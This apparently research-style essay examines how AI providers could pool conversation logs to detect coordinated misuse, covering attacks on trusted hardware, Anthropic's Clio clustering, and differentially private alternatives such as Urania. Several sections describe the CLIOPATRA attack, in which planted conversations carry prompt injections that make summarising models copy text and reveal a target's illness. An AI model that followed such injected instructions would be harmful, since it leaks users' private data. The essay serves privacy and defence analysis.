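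If the rule requires activity at two providers, provider A learns from even a correct alert that its customer also uses a rival, and what kind of thing the customer does there. A dishonest provider could test for this by adding a false entry with someone's payment details to its own log and waiting for an alert.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts before any alert would not stop such a provider, since it could invent the other accounts. Cheu and colleagues give the same reason for using minimum group sizes only where the operator is trustworthy. Differential privacy still protects a real person when the other records are fake.

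The output rule also determines how much of the detector can stay secret. If the hardware releases only noisy totals, the pool could keep its prompt and detection rules private and change them weekly, because the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on them. Google's newer system allows secret processing of each user's data for this reason. If the hardware releases named alerts, the prompt determines whose name gets out, so the members would have to approve every change to it. Publishing the detection rules would help users check them, but it would also make them easier for attackers to avoid.

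A second sealed system could review flagged cases before any names are released. Gloria Z suggests something similar for a single AI service, where flagged data goes to another private system for a decision. With pooled logs, this could reduce wrong alerts, but the remaining alerts would still reveal to a provider some of its customers' activity elsewhere.

### Attacks on the hardware

A broken TEE could expose conversations from all four providers, whereas someone who broke the pool's secure aggregation would learn four counts a week. Researchers have published several ways to break TEEs since October 2025. Most require control of the server, which the pool's host would have.

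Some attacks also need brief physical access to the machine. TEE.fail (October 2025) uses a device that reads traffic between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the attack works against the latest Intel and AMD TEEs and also breaks attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. DDRop (September 2026) uses a device that costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

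The chip makers do not promise protection against such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the attacks are out of scope, and AMD took the same position. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* adds that a simple software patch is not feasible.

Other attacks need only software, and AMD treats these as flaws to fix. AMD rated StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, as medium severity and had already released updates for it, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). Fabricked, disclosed in April, was more serious for pooled logs because it lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations. AMD acknowledged it and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric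 to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

The updates have not ended the problem. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software-only attack with similar effects. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to extract data from SEV-SNP machines, and AMD has assigned the vulnerability a number.

Developers' mistakes can also weaken the security of a system whose TEE works as designed. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded settings after the chip had computed the system's hash, so an insider could have added malicious code without changing the attestation. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed 16 issues fully and four partly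 before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Attestation may not establish which machine receives the data. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine trusted execution environment (TEE) to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

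Google expects researchers to find more leaks. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system that combines a TEE with secure aggregation, so that individual contributions stay encrypted even inside the hardware. This would protect a pool's counts if the TEE failed, but not joined logs, because the program has to decrypt individual records to compare them.

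A pool could reduce the risk by keeping its servers outside the control of all four members, sending as few fields as possible and deleting the keys soon after each analysis. Members that are also cloud companies would be poor hosts, however good their security, because they would control the machines holding their rivals' data.

### The cost of running large models inside

As of June 2026, Google's production system used only ordinary processors and handled up to roughly 100,000 inputs per batch. The pool would need about 400 such batches each week to classify one conversation from each of its 40 million accounts. Tandon describes speed and memory as significant obstacles to larger workloads and to models with more than 20 billion parameters.

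The providers could reduce the workload by screening their own logs first and sending only suspicious entries. In the four-provider example, this might leave fewer than 2,000 accounts to compare. But the screening would miss a task divided into harmless-looking steps, and finding these tasks is one of the main reasons to join the logs.

Specialised chips are making larger models practical. Google already runs its Gemini models in sealed hardware to answer individual users' requests, according to Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026). In November 2026, Google announced a system that extends AMD's protection to Google's own AI chips. Google says this causes almost no loss of speed. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* notes that important security details remain unpublished.

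### Who approves the code

Attestation can prove that the agreed program is running, but somebody still has to judge whether the program is safe. Phones running Google's Recorder app check that a policy is in the public log. This check doesn't show whether the policy protects the phones' owners, so Google relies on outsiders to read the code. Those readers must also be able to build the program themselves and get the same hash as the running program, because otherwise the published code might not be what the server runs.

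Each provider in a pool could refuse to encrypt its logs under a policy its own engineers had not approved. This would give every member a veto, even over urgent changes to the detector. Releasing only noisy totals would require fewer approvals, because members could approve the counting program once and let the prompt vary. For named alerts, members might let an outside auditor inspect the rule in confidence, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

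Everyone would also have to trust the chip makers. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key could produce a valid attestation for a program that isn't running. Google's design assumes the maker and the operator are independent and don't collude. Gloria Z suggests involving keys from more parties, which would make forgery harder. Running the joined analysis on a second maker's chips as well would not make the logs safer, because a failure in either copy would expose them.

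## Clustering conversations by topic and the leaks this allows

Secure hardware restricts who can read the joined logs, but somebody still has to tell the program what to look for. Clustering can find patterns that nobody described in advance. A program groups conversations by meaning and titles each group, so analysts read a list of topics instead of the conversations.

Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented system of this kind. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, but most of the published tests use the old name. Anthropic has used it to find networks of abusive accounts on its own service. Its design suggests that it could also be used across rival providers. Its privacy protections are practical rules with no mathematical guarantee.

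### From conversations to clusters

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five stages:

1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Each answer is called a facet. Ordinary code works out simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
2. A small language model converts one of the written facets into an embedding of 768 numbers.
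3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It starts with k points as centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.
4. Claude reads 50 facets from each cluster and 50 similar ones from just outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. Claude groups the clusters under broader headings, working only from their titles and descriptions.

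In one example, a user wanted a caption for a video about marketing a small business. Clio put the conversation in a cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics", under a broader heading about digital marketing.

The question Claude answers about each conversation in the first stage determines which conversations are grouped together. Accounts that reuse one elaborate prompt for many subjects will be scattered across clusters if Claude describes the topic, but may be in the same cluster if it describes the style of prompting.

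The number of clusters matters just as much. If a pool sorted 40 million conversations into 10,000 clusters, the average cluster would hold 4,000. A campaign of 160 conversations would make up about 4% of such a cluster and supply only about two of the 50 facets that Claude reads, so the title would almost certainly describe something else. Anthropic keeps its value of k secret because an attacker could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. If a pool clustered jointly, every member might have to know it.

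The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations, with an average of 100 per cluster, would cost $48.81 in model fees. At those 2024 prices, processing one conversation from each of the pool's 40 million accounts would cost about $19,500.

### Four layers of protection and their tests

Clio's output is free text, which makes formal guarantees such as differential privacy hard to apply. Tamkin and colleagues rely instead on four safeguards, in the hope that one will catch what another misses:

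- Claude leaves private information out of each facet.
- Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
- Claude leaves private information out of each cluster's description.
- A model audits the finished descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

They define private information broadly. It includes anything that points to a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

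As a test of the safeguards, a model graded the privacy of 5,000 conversations at successive stages. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the facets and none of the cluster descriptions. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, half of which contained invented private details.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it assigned 84% correctly. They attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected both the analysis and the writing of the test conversations. The categories also overlapped.

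These results are good evidence that Clio can measure common topics, but weaker evidence that it can find a small campaign, because each of the 20 categories held almost a thousand conversations.

Anthropic is more cautious about the clusters in its later *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), warning that two runs on the same data produce different clusters and that descriptions tend to overstate harm. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one cluster. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for seeing what each category contains.

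### Coordinated abuse and the unprotected version

Clio's best results in detecting abuse came from accounts that looked harmless individually. Anthropic's blog post *Clio* (2024) reports that in late September 2024 the system found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Many of the accounts had asked for keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination did, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

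Tamkin and colleagues describe two other cases. Many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, and several others were reselling access to Claude. A search for matching strings would have missed some of the abuse, because the wording or format varied while the meaning stayed the same. In each case, authorised staff reviewed the conversations before acting, and Anthropic does not ban accounts based on a cluster alone.

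Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation of it, and that they wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

However, these safety runs switch off two of the four safeguards, the minimum cluster size and the final audit, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this a "different version" of the system. Anthropic limits access to a small number of staff.

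The published privacy tests cover the research version, while the version that caught the spam network had weaker protections and stricter access rules. A pool therefore could not assume it would get both the privacy measured in those tests and the ability to detect such networks. Strict access rules would also be harder to maintain among four competitors than among one company's staff.

Neither version is suited to rare events. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also warn that it may miss a harmful task split into requests to different models. Pooling would bring those requests into one analysis, but k-means would probably put them in separate clusters, because it groups similar conversations and the steps of a split task may have little in common.

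### Four suppressed clusters of 40 accounts

In the four-provider example, suppose each campaign account has one conversation and these conversations form their own cluster at each provider. If each provider publishes only clusters with at least 50 accounts, all four suppress the campaign's cluster, which has 40 accounts at each provider. If the pool combines the conversations before it applies the minimum, it finds one cluster of 160 accounts and publishes it.

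An uneven split would help a little. If each campaign account were on a randomly chosen provider, there would be about a one-in-six chance that at least one provider had 50 or more of them.

A provider's own safety staff could see its cluster of 40, because safety runs have no minimum size. They might still overlook it, because ten million conversations, at an average of 100 per cluster, would produce about 100,000 clusters, and this one might look like an ordinary topic. They might have no reason to examine it until they learned that the same new cluster had appeared at four companies at once.

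Sampling can hide the campaign much earlier. Anthropic's recent studies each drew about 250,000 conversations. A sample of that size from one provider's ten million would contain, on average, one conversation from the campaign, and pooling such samples from all four providers would give an average of four. To have an even chance of reaching the minimum of 50, the pool would need to include about 31% of all conversations.

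Real misuse can be almost as rare as the invented campaign, which involves four accounts per million. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that requests violating the company's election rules made up about 0.002%, five times the campaign's rate. If that share applies to the full sample, it amounts to about five conversations.

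### What the providers could exchange

Finished descriptions are the easiest thing to share, and Anthropic has already released some. In a pilot it reported in August 2026, it gave aggregate results to research groups at Stanford and Oxford and to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations, but none saw them. The results are now public.

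Anthropic's staff read every cluster before release and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study, according to the appendix. Anthropic says the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. A pool that published every week would need a faster method.

In Clio's last stage, Claude groups clusters using only their titles and descriptions, so it could combine clusters from four providers in the same way. But the campaign would be missing, because every provider would have dropped its cluster before sharing. Lowering the minimum to 25 would keep those clusters but expose smaller groups. Anthropic instead plans to raise its minimums substantially for future releases.

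Sharing the facets would let the pool cluster first and apply the minimum afterwards, but each facet summarises one person's conversation. At the 1.5% rate found in Anthropic's test, about 600,000 of 40 million facets would contain private information.

The providers could share embeddings instead if they all used the same facet questions and embedding model. The cluster of 160 would appear, but nobody could write its description without the text. Embeddings are also not anonymous, since researchers have recovered text from them.

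k-means offers a more private option, because it doesn't need the individual embeddings in one place. Each provider can assign its own conversations to the nearest shared centre. For each centre j, provider p then needs to send only the number of its conversations, n, and the sum of their embeddings, S. The new centre is

c_j = (S_1j + S_2j + S_3j + S_4j) / (n_1j + n_2j + n_3j + n_4j)

Secure aggregation can compute both totals without revealing any provider's share. With 400,000 clusters, each provider would send about 307 million numbers per round, which is manageable between data centres. Once the providers learned that a cluster contained 160 accounts in total, each could examine its own 40 conversations under its usual rules, without having to share any text.

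The intermediate results can still leak information. If a cluster contains only one conversation, its centre is that conversation's embedding, so the pool would have to add noise or withhold the centres of small clusters. It could also fix the centres in advance, using a public collection such as WildChat, which contains about a million chatbot conversations. However, in Anthropic's pilot, some research questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. A new kind of misuse might also have no centre nearby and be assigned to an unrelated topic.

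| What leaves each provider | Does the campaign's cluster appear? | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Finished descriptions, minimum of 50 | No | Broad topics and their sizes |
| Facets | Yes | A short summary of every conversation |
| Embeddings | Yes, but without a description | Some of the text behind each embedding |
| Totals for shared centres | Yes, but without a description | Cluster sizes and average embeddings |
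| Encrypted logs sent to secure hardware | Yes | Whatever the program releases |

The table assumes that the providers analyse every conversation and use enough clusters to keep the campaign separate. In the last row, a program like Clio would run inside the secure hardware and release only descriptions of clusters that met the minimum. The hardware would hide the facets, but a description could still reveal something private.

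### Leaks from quotation

A cluster description leaks most directly when it repeats a user's words. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this by planting fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the descriptions quoted example conversations, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any.

Mehta then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and masked anything that looked like an identifier. The leaks fell to zero, but this is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the masking rules included patterns for the planted strings. The test also counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a paraphrase that identified someone. Clio prompts its model for common themes instead of quotations, so Mehta's 50 of 52 is not an estimate of how often Clio leaks.

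The effect on detection matters more to a pool. The minimum cluster size reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, although the 32 still contained 93% of the planted strings. It removed little of the data but many of the small topics, and a new campaign would begin as one of these.

### Extracting an illness with planted conversations

CanaryBench measures accidental leaks, but Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider can also cause a leak deliberately. They first published the attack in March 2026 and tested it on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations.

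Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 and the attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker plants 49 conversations that mention those details, so that their embeddings lie close to that of the target's conversation. If the target's conversation joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a description; otherwise, Clio drops the cluster. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to protect the target, to infer that another conversation has joined the planted ones.

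The planted conversations also contain instructions for the models that process them (prompt injection). Some make the first model copy the planted text into the facet unchanged. Others make the model that describes the cluster include the target's illness. The attacker then searches the published descriptions for the known details and learns the illness from them.

The researchers ran the attack on 100 targets, each hidden among 1,000 WildChat conversations. With Claude models running Clio, the attacker named the right illness in 39% of cases. An AI model given only the target's age, gender and symptom was correct in 22%.

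The 39% includes cases in which the attacker found nothing in the descriptions and used that guess instead. In a more cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a description contained an illness. The attacker answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. This may be the worse privacy breach, because the attacker knows which answers to trust.

Other models protected the targets less well. With Qwen models, the cautious attacker answered for 65% of the targets and was right 98% of the time. Clio's prompts were written for Claude, which may explain part of the difference. A pool that chose one open-weight model for all its members would need to run new tests on that model.

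The attack became less effective as the dataset grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Larger datasets have more clusters, so the planted conversations are less likely to land in the same cluster as the target's. Nobody has tested the attack on millions of conversations, and the 2% figure represents only two of 100 targets, which is too few to extrapolate from.

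Across four families of models, the attacker extracted the illness with confidence from 163 clusters. The automated auditor marked none of these clusters as a privacy violation and gave more than half of them its top score. Its typical explanation was that the descriptions contained no names and that age, gender and illness were general information. These failures weaken the 2024 finding that no cluster description contained private information, since that test relied on the same kind of auditor.

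Human reviewers might notice a suspicious description, so the researchers made a version of the attack that disguises the result as an ordinary research request. With Claude models, only about 15% of these descriptions still contained the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attack succeeded almost as often as before. In a separate test, the researchers extracted a secret software access key, which would be practically impossible to guess, from 56 of 100 programming conversations.

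### How practical the attack is

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. They say the company acknowledged the general risk, questioned whether an attacker could do this in practice, and listed possible improvements, such as better filtering and restricted access.

The appendix from August 2026 is the closest thing to a public reply, although it does not name the attack. Anthropic says that planting conversations is possible but too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would then have to be selected by random sampling and get past automated and human review.

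Sampling is a substantial obstacle to an attacker. If a study includes one conversation in 40, the attacker must plant nearly 2,000 conversations to get about 49 into it, and the target's own conversation has a 97.5% chance of being left out.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, the auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but could not identify any user. However, they worked from clusters that Anthropic had already produced and could not have planted conversations beforehand, so their result provides little evidence about this attack.

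Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside studies give attackers new opportunities, because the researchers or their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. They add that attackers already send Anthropic's models very large numbers of conversations, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

Desfontaines, the privacy consultant, takes a position between the two in his blog post *Research highlight*. He points out that researchers have known for decades that an attacker can defeat minimum group sizes by adding fake records, and that Anthropic's original analysis of the risks left this out. Yet he accepts that Clio might not need differential privacy while its results stay inside one company with good security. He objects to Anthropic presenting the design as safe in itself, because this could lead others to use it in riskier settings, which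 would include a pool of competitors.

### An attack through any member of a pool

No one has tested Cliopatra on a pool, but judging by how it works, pooling would probably weaken several of the defences Anthropic relies on. An attacker could target a customer of provider A by planting conversations at provider B. The pool's resistance would then depend on the member worst at detecting fake accounts.

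The attacker could also divide the 49 accounts among the four providers, so each would have only 12 or 13 to notice. The pool exists to find activity split up in this way. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distillation campaigns obtain about 90% to 99% less data because of new methods. Cliopatra needs far fewer conversations than these campaigns do, so measures against bulk copying might not stop it.

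A pool would also lose much of the protection that comes from sampling and secrecy. If it ran every week, an attacker would not have to guess the dates. The pool would also have to analyse at least 31% of conversations to have a reasonable chance of detecting the campaign. At that rate, the attacker would need to plant only about 160 conversations instead of 2,000, and the pool would include the target's conversation almost a third of the time.

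A dishonest member would be the most dangerous attacker. As with named alerts, it could invent entries in its own log. It would also know the minimum cluster size, the questions and the schedule, and it would receive the results.

The pool could guard against a single dishonest member by leaving out the largest contributor before applying the minimum. The campaign would still pass, with 120 accounts at the other three providers. If one member had planted 49 conversations, only the target's conversation would remain, and the pool would drop the cluster. An outsider could defeat this rule by planting about 66 conversations evenly across all four providers.

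Raising the minimum would make the attack harder. With a minimum of 1,000, the attacker would need 999 accounts. If Claude still read only 50 facets per cluster, it would read the target's 5% of the time. But with any minimum above 160, even the pooled logs would not reveal the campaign.

Fixed labels would remove the free text that the attack depends on. Annamalai and colleagues describe how OpenAI sorts conversations with five classifiers, each with up to 333 predefined labels, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. They think this makes it unlikely that an attacker could extract arbitrary details, though an attacker could still plant conversations to push a rare label over the minimum. A pool that used fixed labels would also lose the chance to find kinds of misuse that nobody had listed. It could instead keep the clusters and add noise, as in Urania, a differentially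 private system that resisted the same attack better than Clio did.

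## Clustering with a formal privacy guarantee

Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise wherever a single conversation could change the result. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as the first system to summarise chatbot conversations with differential privacy from start to finish. Google has since used it to study real Gemini conversations. No group of AI providers has announced plans to run it on pooled logs.

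### From conversations to keywords

Urania works in six steps:

1. As in Clio, one model summarises each conversation and another turns the summary into an embedding.
2. A private version of k-means chooses the cluster centres, with enough noise that no single embedding can move them much. Each conversation then joins the cluster with the nearest centre. The list of who joined which cluster stays secret.
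3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops the cluster if the noisy size is below a cut-off.
4. A language model reads the summaries of a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list of about 200.
5. The program counts how often each keyword occurs in the cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest totals.
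6. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

Three of these steps use up privacy budget: choosing the centres, measuring the sizes and counting the keywords. Liu and colleagues prove that the total is the sum of the three:

ε = ε_centres + ε_sizes + ε_keywords

A conversation belongs to only one cluster, so it can affect only that cluster's size and keyword counts. Publishing the sizes of 3,000 clusters therefore uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing one. If the keyword list comes from private conversations, building it uses additional budget. In the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the total privacy budget was 5, with 2 for the cluster centres and 1 each for the sizes, the keyword counts and the keyword list.

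The proof holds even if the language models misbehave. If a conversation contains a prompt injection that tells the model to copy out a patient's name, the program ignores the name because it counts only words on the list. The injection can still make the model choose five misleading keywords, but the noise is large enough to mask a change of one in each of five counts. The model that writes the description never sees a conversation, so it has no private text to repeat.

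*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) concludes that the model cannot reveal sensitive data. This claim is a little too strong for the privacy budgets tested. With a total budget of 5, including one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely. With a total of 17, the loosest setting, it can make a result up to 24 million times as likely.

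### The topics that disappear

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared it with Simple-Clio, their simplified version of Clio, and measured what share of the topics in Simple-Clio's summaries also appeared in Urania's.

| Budget for centres | Budget for keyword counts | Total ε | Topic coverage | Comparisons in which Urania's summary won |
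|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | – | 0.907 | – |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

The totals include 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

Between the loosest and the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, so the average cluster became roughly twelve times as large. At first, coverage fell faster than the number of clusters. Lowering the total budget from 17 to 14 removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, though they could not tell which. They mainly blame the clustering algorithm, which finds fewer usable centres as the budget shrinks and puts many centres where there are few or no conversations.

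A rough calculation suggests that small clusters lose the most accuracy. The simplest private way to find a cluster's centre is to add up its embeddings, add noise to the sum and divide by the number of conversations. If every embedding has a length of 1, one conversation can change the sum by at most 1. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, each of the sum's 768 components needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 5.5, which gives the noise vector a length of about 152.

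The noise is negligible when divided among 10,000 conversations. When it is divided among the campaign's 160 conversations in the four-provider example, its length is 0.95, about the same as the centre's. The campaign's conversations would probably lie closer to the centre of some larger topic and join that cluster instead. For one provider's 40 conversations, the noise would be nearly four times as long as the centre. Google uses a more elaborate algorithm, but nobody has published a test of how small a group it can find.

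If the campaign got its own cluster, the later steps would cause little trouble. At a privacy budget of 1, the noise added to the cluster's size has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the noise added to each keyword count has one of about 7. Among 200 keywords, the largest noise value is typically about 25. The count for a keyword that occurred in all 160 conversations would easily exceed that, as long as the program counted most of the conversations and not just a small sample.

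### Why the vaguer summaries won

The last column of the table shows how often a language model chose Urania's summary over the other system's summary of the same conversation. It did so in 62% to 70% of cases across all settings tested. Surprisingly, the figure was 64% at the strictest setting, where 92% of the topics were lost.

Liu and colleagues suggest that generating summaries from frequent keywords makes them shorter and more focused, but their examples suggest that Urania's summaries are broader rather than more focused. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Simple-Clio's cluster was called "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania's was "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues concede that a language model may mistake breadth for comprehensiveness and that people might judge the summaries differently. Both systems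 scored poorly, below 1.4 out of 5, when the model rated them separately.

For a pool, the main problem is that the comparison starts from a random sample of conversations, and most conversations are about common subjects. A system could therefore lose every rare topic and still win the comparison. If one conversation in 250,000 belonged to a campaign, the evaluator would need an average of 250,000 comparisons to encounter one.

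Another of the measurements has a similar limitation. Liu and colleagues matched each of Urania's summaries to the most similar one from Simple-Clio. The average similarity stayed between 0.73 and 0.77 and was highest at the strictest privacy setting. This confirms that the surviving summaries describe real topics, but a topic that has disappeared has no summary to compare, so its loss doesn't lower the score.

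### Keywords for misuse that nobody has named

A cluster's description can express only what the keyword list allows. Liu and colleagues think "Russian" may have been missing from their list, which would explain the odd title. A new kind of misuse could be poorly described for the same reason. Suppose a campaign uses models to forge veterinary prescriptions, and the closest keywords on the list are "health", "animals" and "document writing". Even a cluster that captured the campaign perfectly would get a title about animal health documents, and an analyst would have no reason to investigate it.

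Liu and colleagues tried four ways of building the list, with budgets of 8 for the centres and 4 for the keyword counts.

| Source of the keywords | Topic coverage | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Words that are frequent in one conversation but rare elsewhere (TF-IDF), filtered privately | 0.461 | 65% |
| Words a language model picks from each private conversation, filtered privately | 0.589 | 68% |
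| A public collection of conversations, WildChat | 0.514 | 69% |
| The public list, plus privately filtered additions from the private data | 0.446 | 70% |

The public list uses none of the privacy budget but can't include topics newer than its source. The combined list was meant to solve this, yet it had the lowest coverage of the four. The differences are modest, and the test did not include a sudden new topic, so it shows little about which list would cover one.

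The private filter is partition selection, the threshold for unlisted categories described earlier, so a new word can pass if enough conversations share it. In the version that relies on a language model, several thousand words pass. A model then shortens the list to about 200, with instructions to favour common and representative words if necessary. A word for a new kind of misuse could therefore pass the privacy threshold and still be dropped to keep the list short.

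A pool could keep the longer list. With 5,000 keywords, the largest noise value at a privacy budget of 1 rises from about 25 to about 41, still far below 160. Liu and colleagues shortened their list to reduce the damage from noise, which is sensible for describing typical use but less so for finding misuse.

### The attack on Clio, repeated on Urania

Liu and colleagues tested Urania's privacy over 200 runs on 100 artificial conversations, which included a sensitive conversation in half of the runs. They used an attack to guess from the summaries whether the sensitive conversation was present. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against Simple-Clio, which is unprotected; random guessing would score 0.5. Knop and Liu call this evidence of significantly stronger protection. But with 100 runs of each kind, such a score varies by about 0.04 by chance, so the difference could be due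 to chance. An attack that barely works on Simple-Clio also can't show much about how well Urania protects privacy.

Cliopatra, the attack that plants conversations next to a target's, is a harder test. Annamalai and colleagues ran it on a simplified Urania with 1,000 conversations. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and five symptoms. With those details and no summaries, a language model could already guess the illness half the time.

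| Models in the system | Guessing | Urania, ε = 25 | Urania, ε = 50 | Clio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50% | 48% | 83% | 93% |
| Gemma | 50% | 44% | 56% | 71% |
| Llama | 50% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| Claude | 50% | 47% | 53% | 63% |

At ε = 25 the attack did slightly worse than guessing, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated illness in the summary, which misled the attacker. At ε = 50 the leak was substantial with Qwen and small with the other models.

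The test favoured the attacker because the keyword list contained every possible illness, age and gender, and the system published clusters of any size. Urania's cut-off would also make it harder for the attacker to tell whether the target's conversation had joined the planted ones. If the cut-off is 50 and the privacy budget for cluster sizes is 1, a cluster of 49 planted conversations is published 27% of the time, and adding the target's conversation raises this to 73%. In Clio, adding it raises the chance from 0% to 100%.

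The result at ε = 25 is encouraging, but the formal guarantee explains little of it. A budget of 25 allows one conversation to make an output up to 72 billion times as likely, so the guarantee provides almost no protection, and a better attack might succeed. Annamalai and colleagues consider both budgets inadequate for worst-case protection and chose them for comparison with Clio's automated auditor.

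### Many conversations from one user

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation. Annamalai and colleagues assumed that each user has only one, but someone who talks to a chatbot about an illness may do so for weeks, and the privacy losses add up. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that Urania therefore sets no fixed limit on the privacy loss per user, since one person's conversations can affect the cluster centres, several cluster sizes and several sets of keywords. Liu and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

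Including only one randomly chosen conversation per account would be a simple way to make the guarantee cover the whole account. But if each account in a campaign had 50 conversations and only one was suspicious, the program would pick the suspicious one 2% of the time, leaving about three of the campaign's 160 suspicious conversations.

### Two million conversations about images

The largest published use of Urania so far is a study of Google's image generator. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without looking at any image or individual prompt. They report roughly 800 clusters and a total ε of at most 0.04, far below any value in the original tests. The privacy unit is again one conversation.

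Random sampling helps to explain the low figure. If each conversation enters the analysis with probability q, an analysis with budget ε has a smaller effective budget:

ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Sampling one conversation in 50 lowers ε from 1 to 0.034, because most people's conversations are left out of the data. But the same sample would contain only about three conversations from a campaign of 160. Under Clio's minimum cluster size, the pool needed a sampling rate of about 31%, which lowers ε only from 1 to 0.43.

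Some clusters were surprisingly specific. One was called "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores", so private clustering can pick up an odd new fashion if enough people follow it. But the average cluster held about 2,600 conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept only the social clusters that matched trends they already knew from the press, social media and blogs, and dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. These choices suited a study of popular uses, but they would remove an unknown campaign.

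The researchers could not check the classifications against the conversations, because the privacy rules applied to them too. They treat the results as directional rather than precise. They also could not see whether a user returned to the same subject in a second conversation. An investigator following up an alarm in pooled logs would face both problems unless each provider searched its own log.

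### Fixed concepts and invented tables

Newer systems are less free than Urania to discover topics, but they produce figures that analysts can reuse. Razeghi's DP-SPIN starts from a predefined list of concepts. Each conversation gets a total weight of at most 1, divided among a few of these concepts. To protect users, the program adds up each person's weights, scales them down to a fixed limit and then adds noise. A language model describes the result, and a second program rejects any claim that the published figures don't support.

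Because DP-SPIN's list of concepts is fixed, a weekly pool could compare the same concepts from one week to the next. Urania finds new clusters each time it runs, so this week's cluster 212 may have no counterpart in last week's results, and nobody could then tell whether it had grown.

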